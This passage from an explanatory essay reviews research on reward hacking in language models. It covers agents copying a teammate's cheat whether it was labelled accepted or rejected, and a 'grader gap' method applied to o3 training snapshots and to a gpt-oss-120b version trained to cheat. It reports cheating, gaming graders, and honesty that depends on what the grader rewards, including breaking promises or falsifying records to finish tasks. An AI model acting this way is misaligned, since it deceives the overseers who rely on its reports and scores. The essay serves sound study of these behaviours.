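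Vaid then changed only the label on the teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", but most also copied one labelled "rejected". An agent that chose its method purely to get its work accepted should have avoided one that had just failed. Much of the spread looks like imitation, which fits the sceptic's view, although the label did make some difference. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on new problems with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. They might have learned what gets accepted, or they might have continued a pattern.

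Højmark and colleagues came closer to testing for a goal by varying what they taught a model about its grader, the system that scores its work. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and developers who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If the first copy used list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model whose choices depended on neither preference would have a gap of about zero.

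They applied this test to snapshots of o3 from a training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed fairly flat and close to zero. In tests where completing a task required breaking a promise or falsifying a record, the late snapshot's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, they tried it on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

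This is better evidence of a goal than a count of how often a model cheats, because the researchers changed the model's belief about what earns reward and its behaviour changed accordingly. It is also some evidence against Turner's prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning won't make models seek reward for its own sake. But the measure doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval in itself from one that uses approval to protect some other aim. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on these experiments, defines reward-seeking by how much beliefs about the grader change behaviour, so a model can meet the definition without planning.

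Højmark and colleagues add that cheating and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model may cheat out of a narrow habit, without considering the grader, and a model that seeks reward may behave well because it expects good behaviour to be rewarded. Even a large grader gap could come from a general rule such as "do what the grader likes". This rule is more flexible than "go right", because the model has to recall a preference from one set of documents and apply it to an unrelated task. Researchers would have to trace the computation inside the network, as they did for the third move in Leela, to find out whether a model also works out and compares what each answer would lead to.
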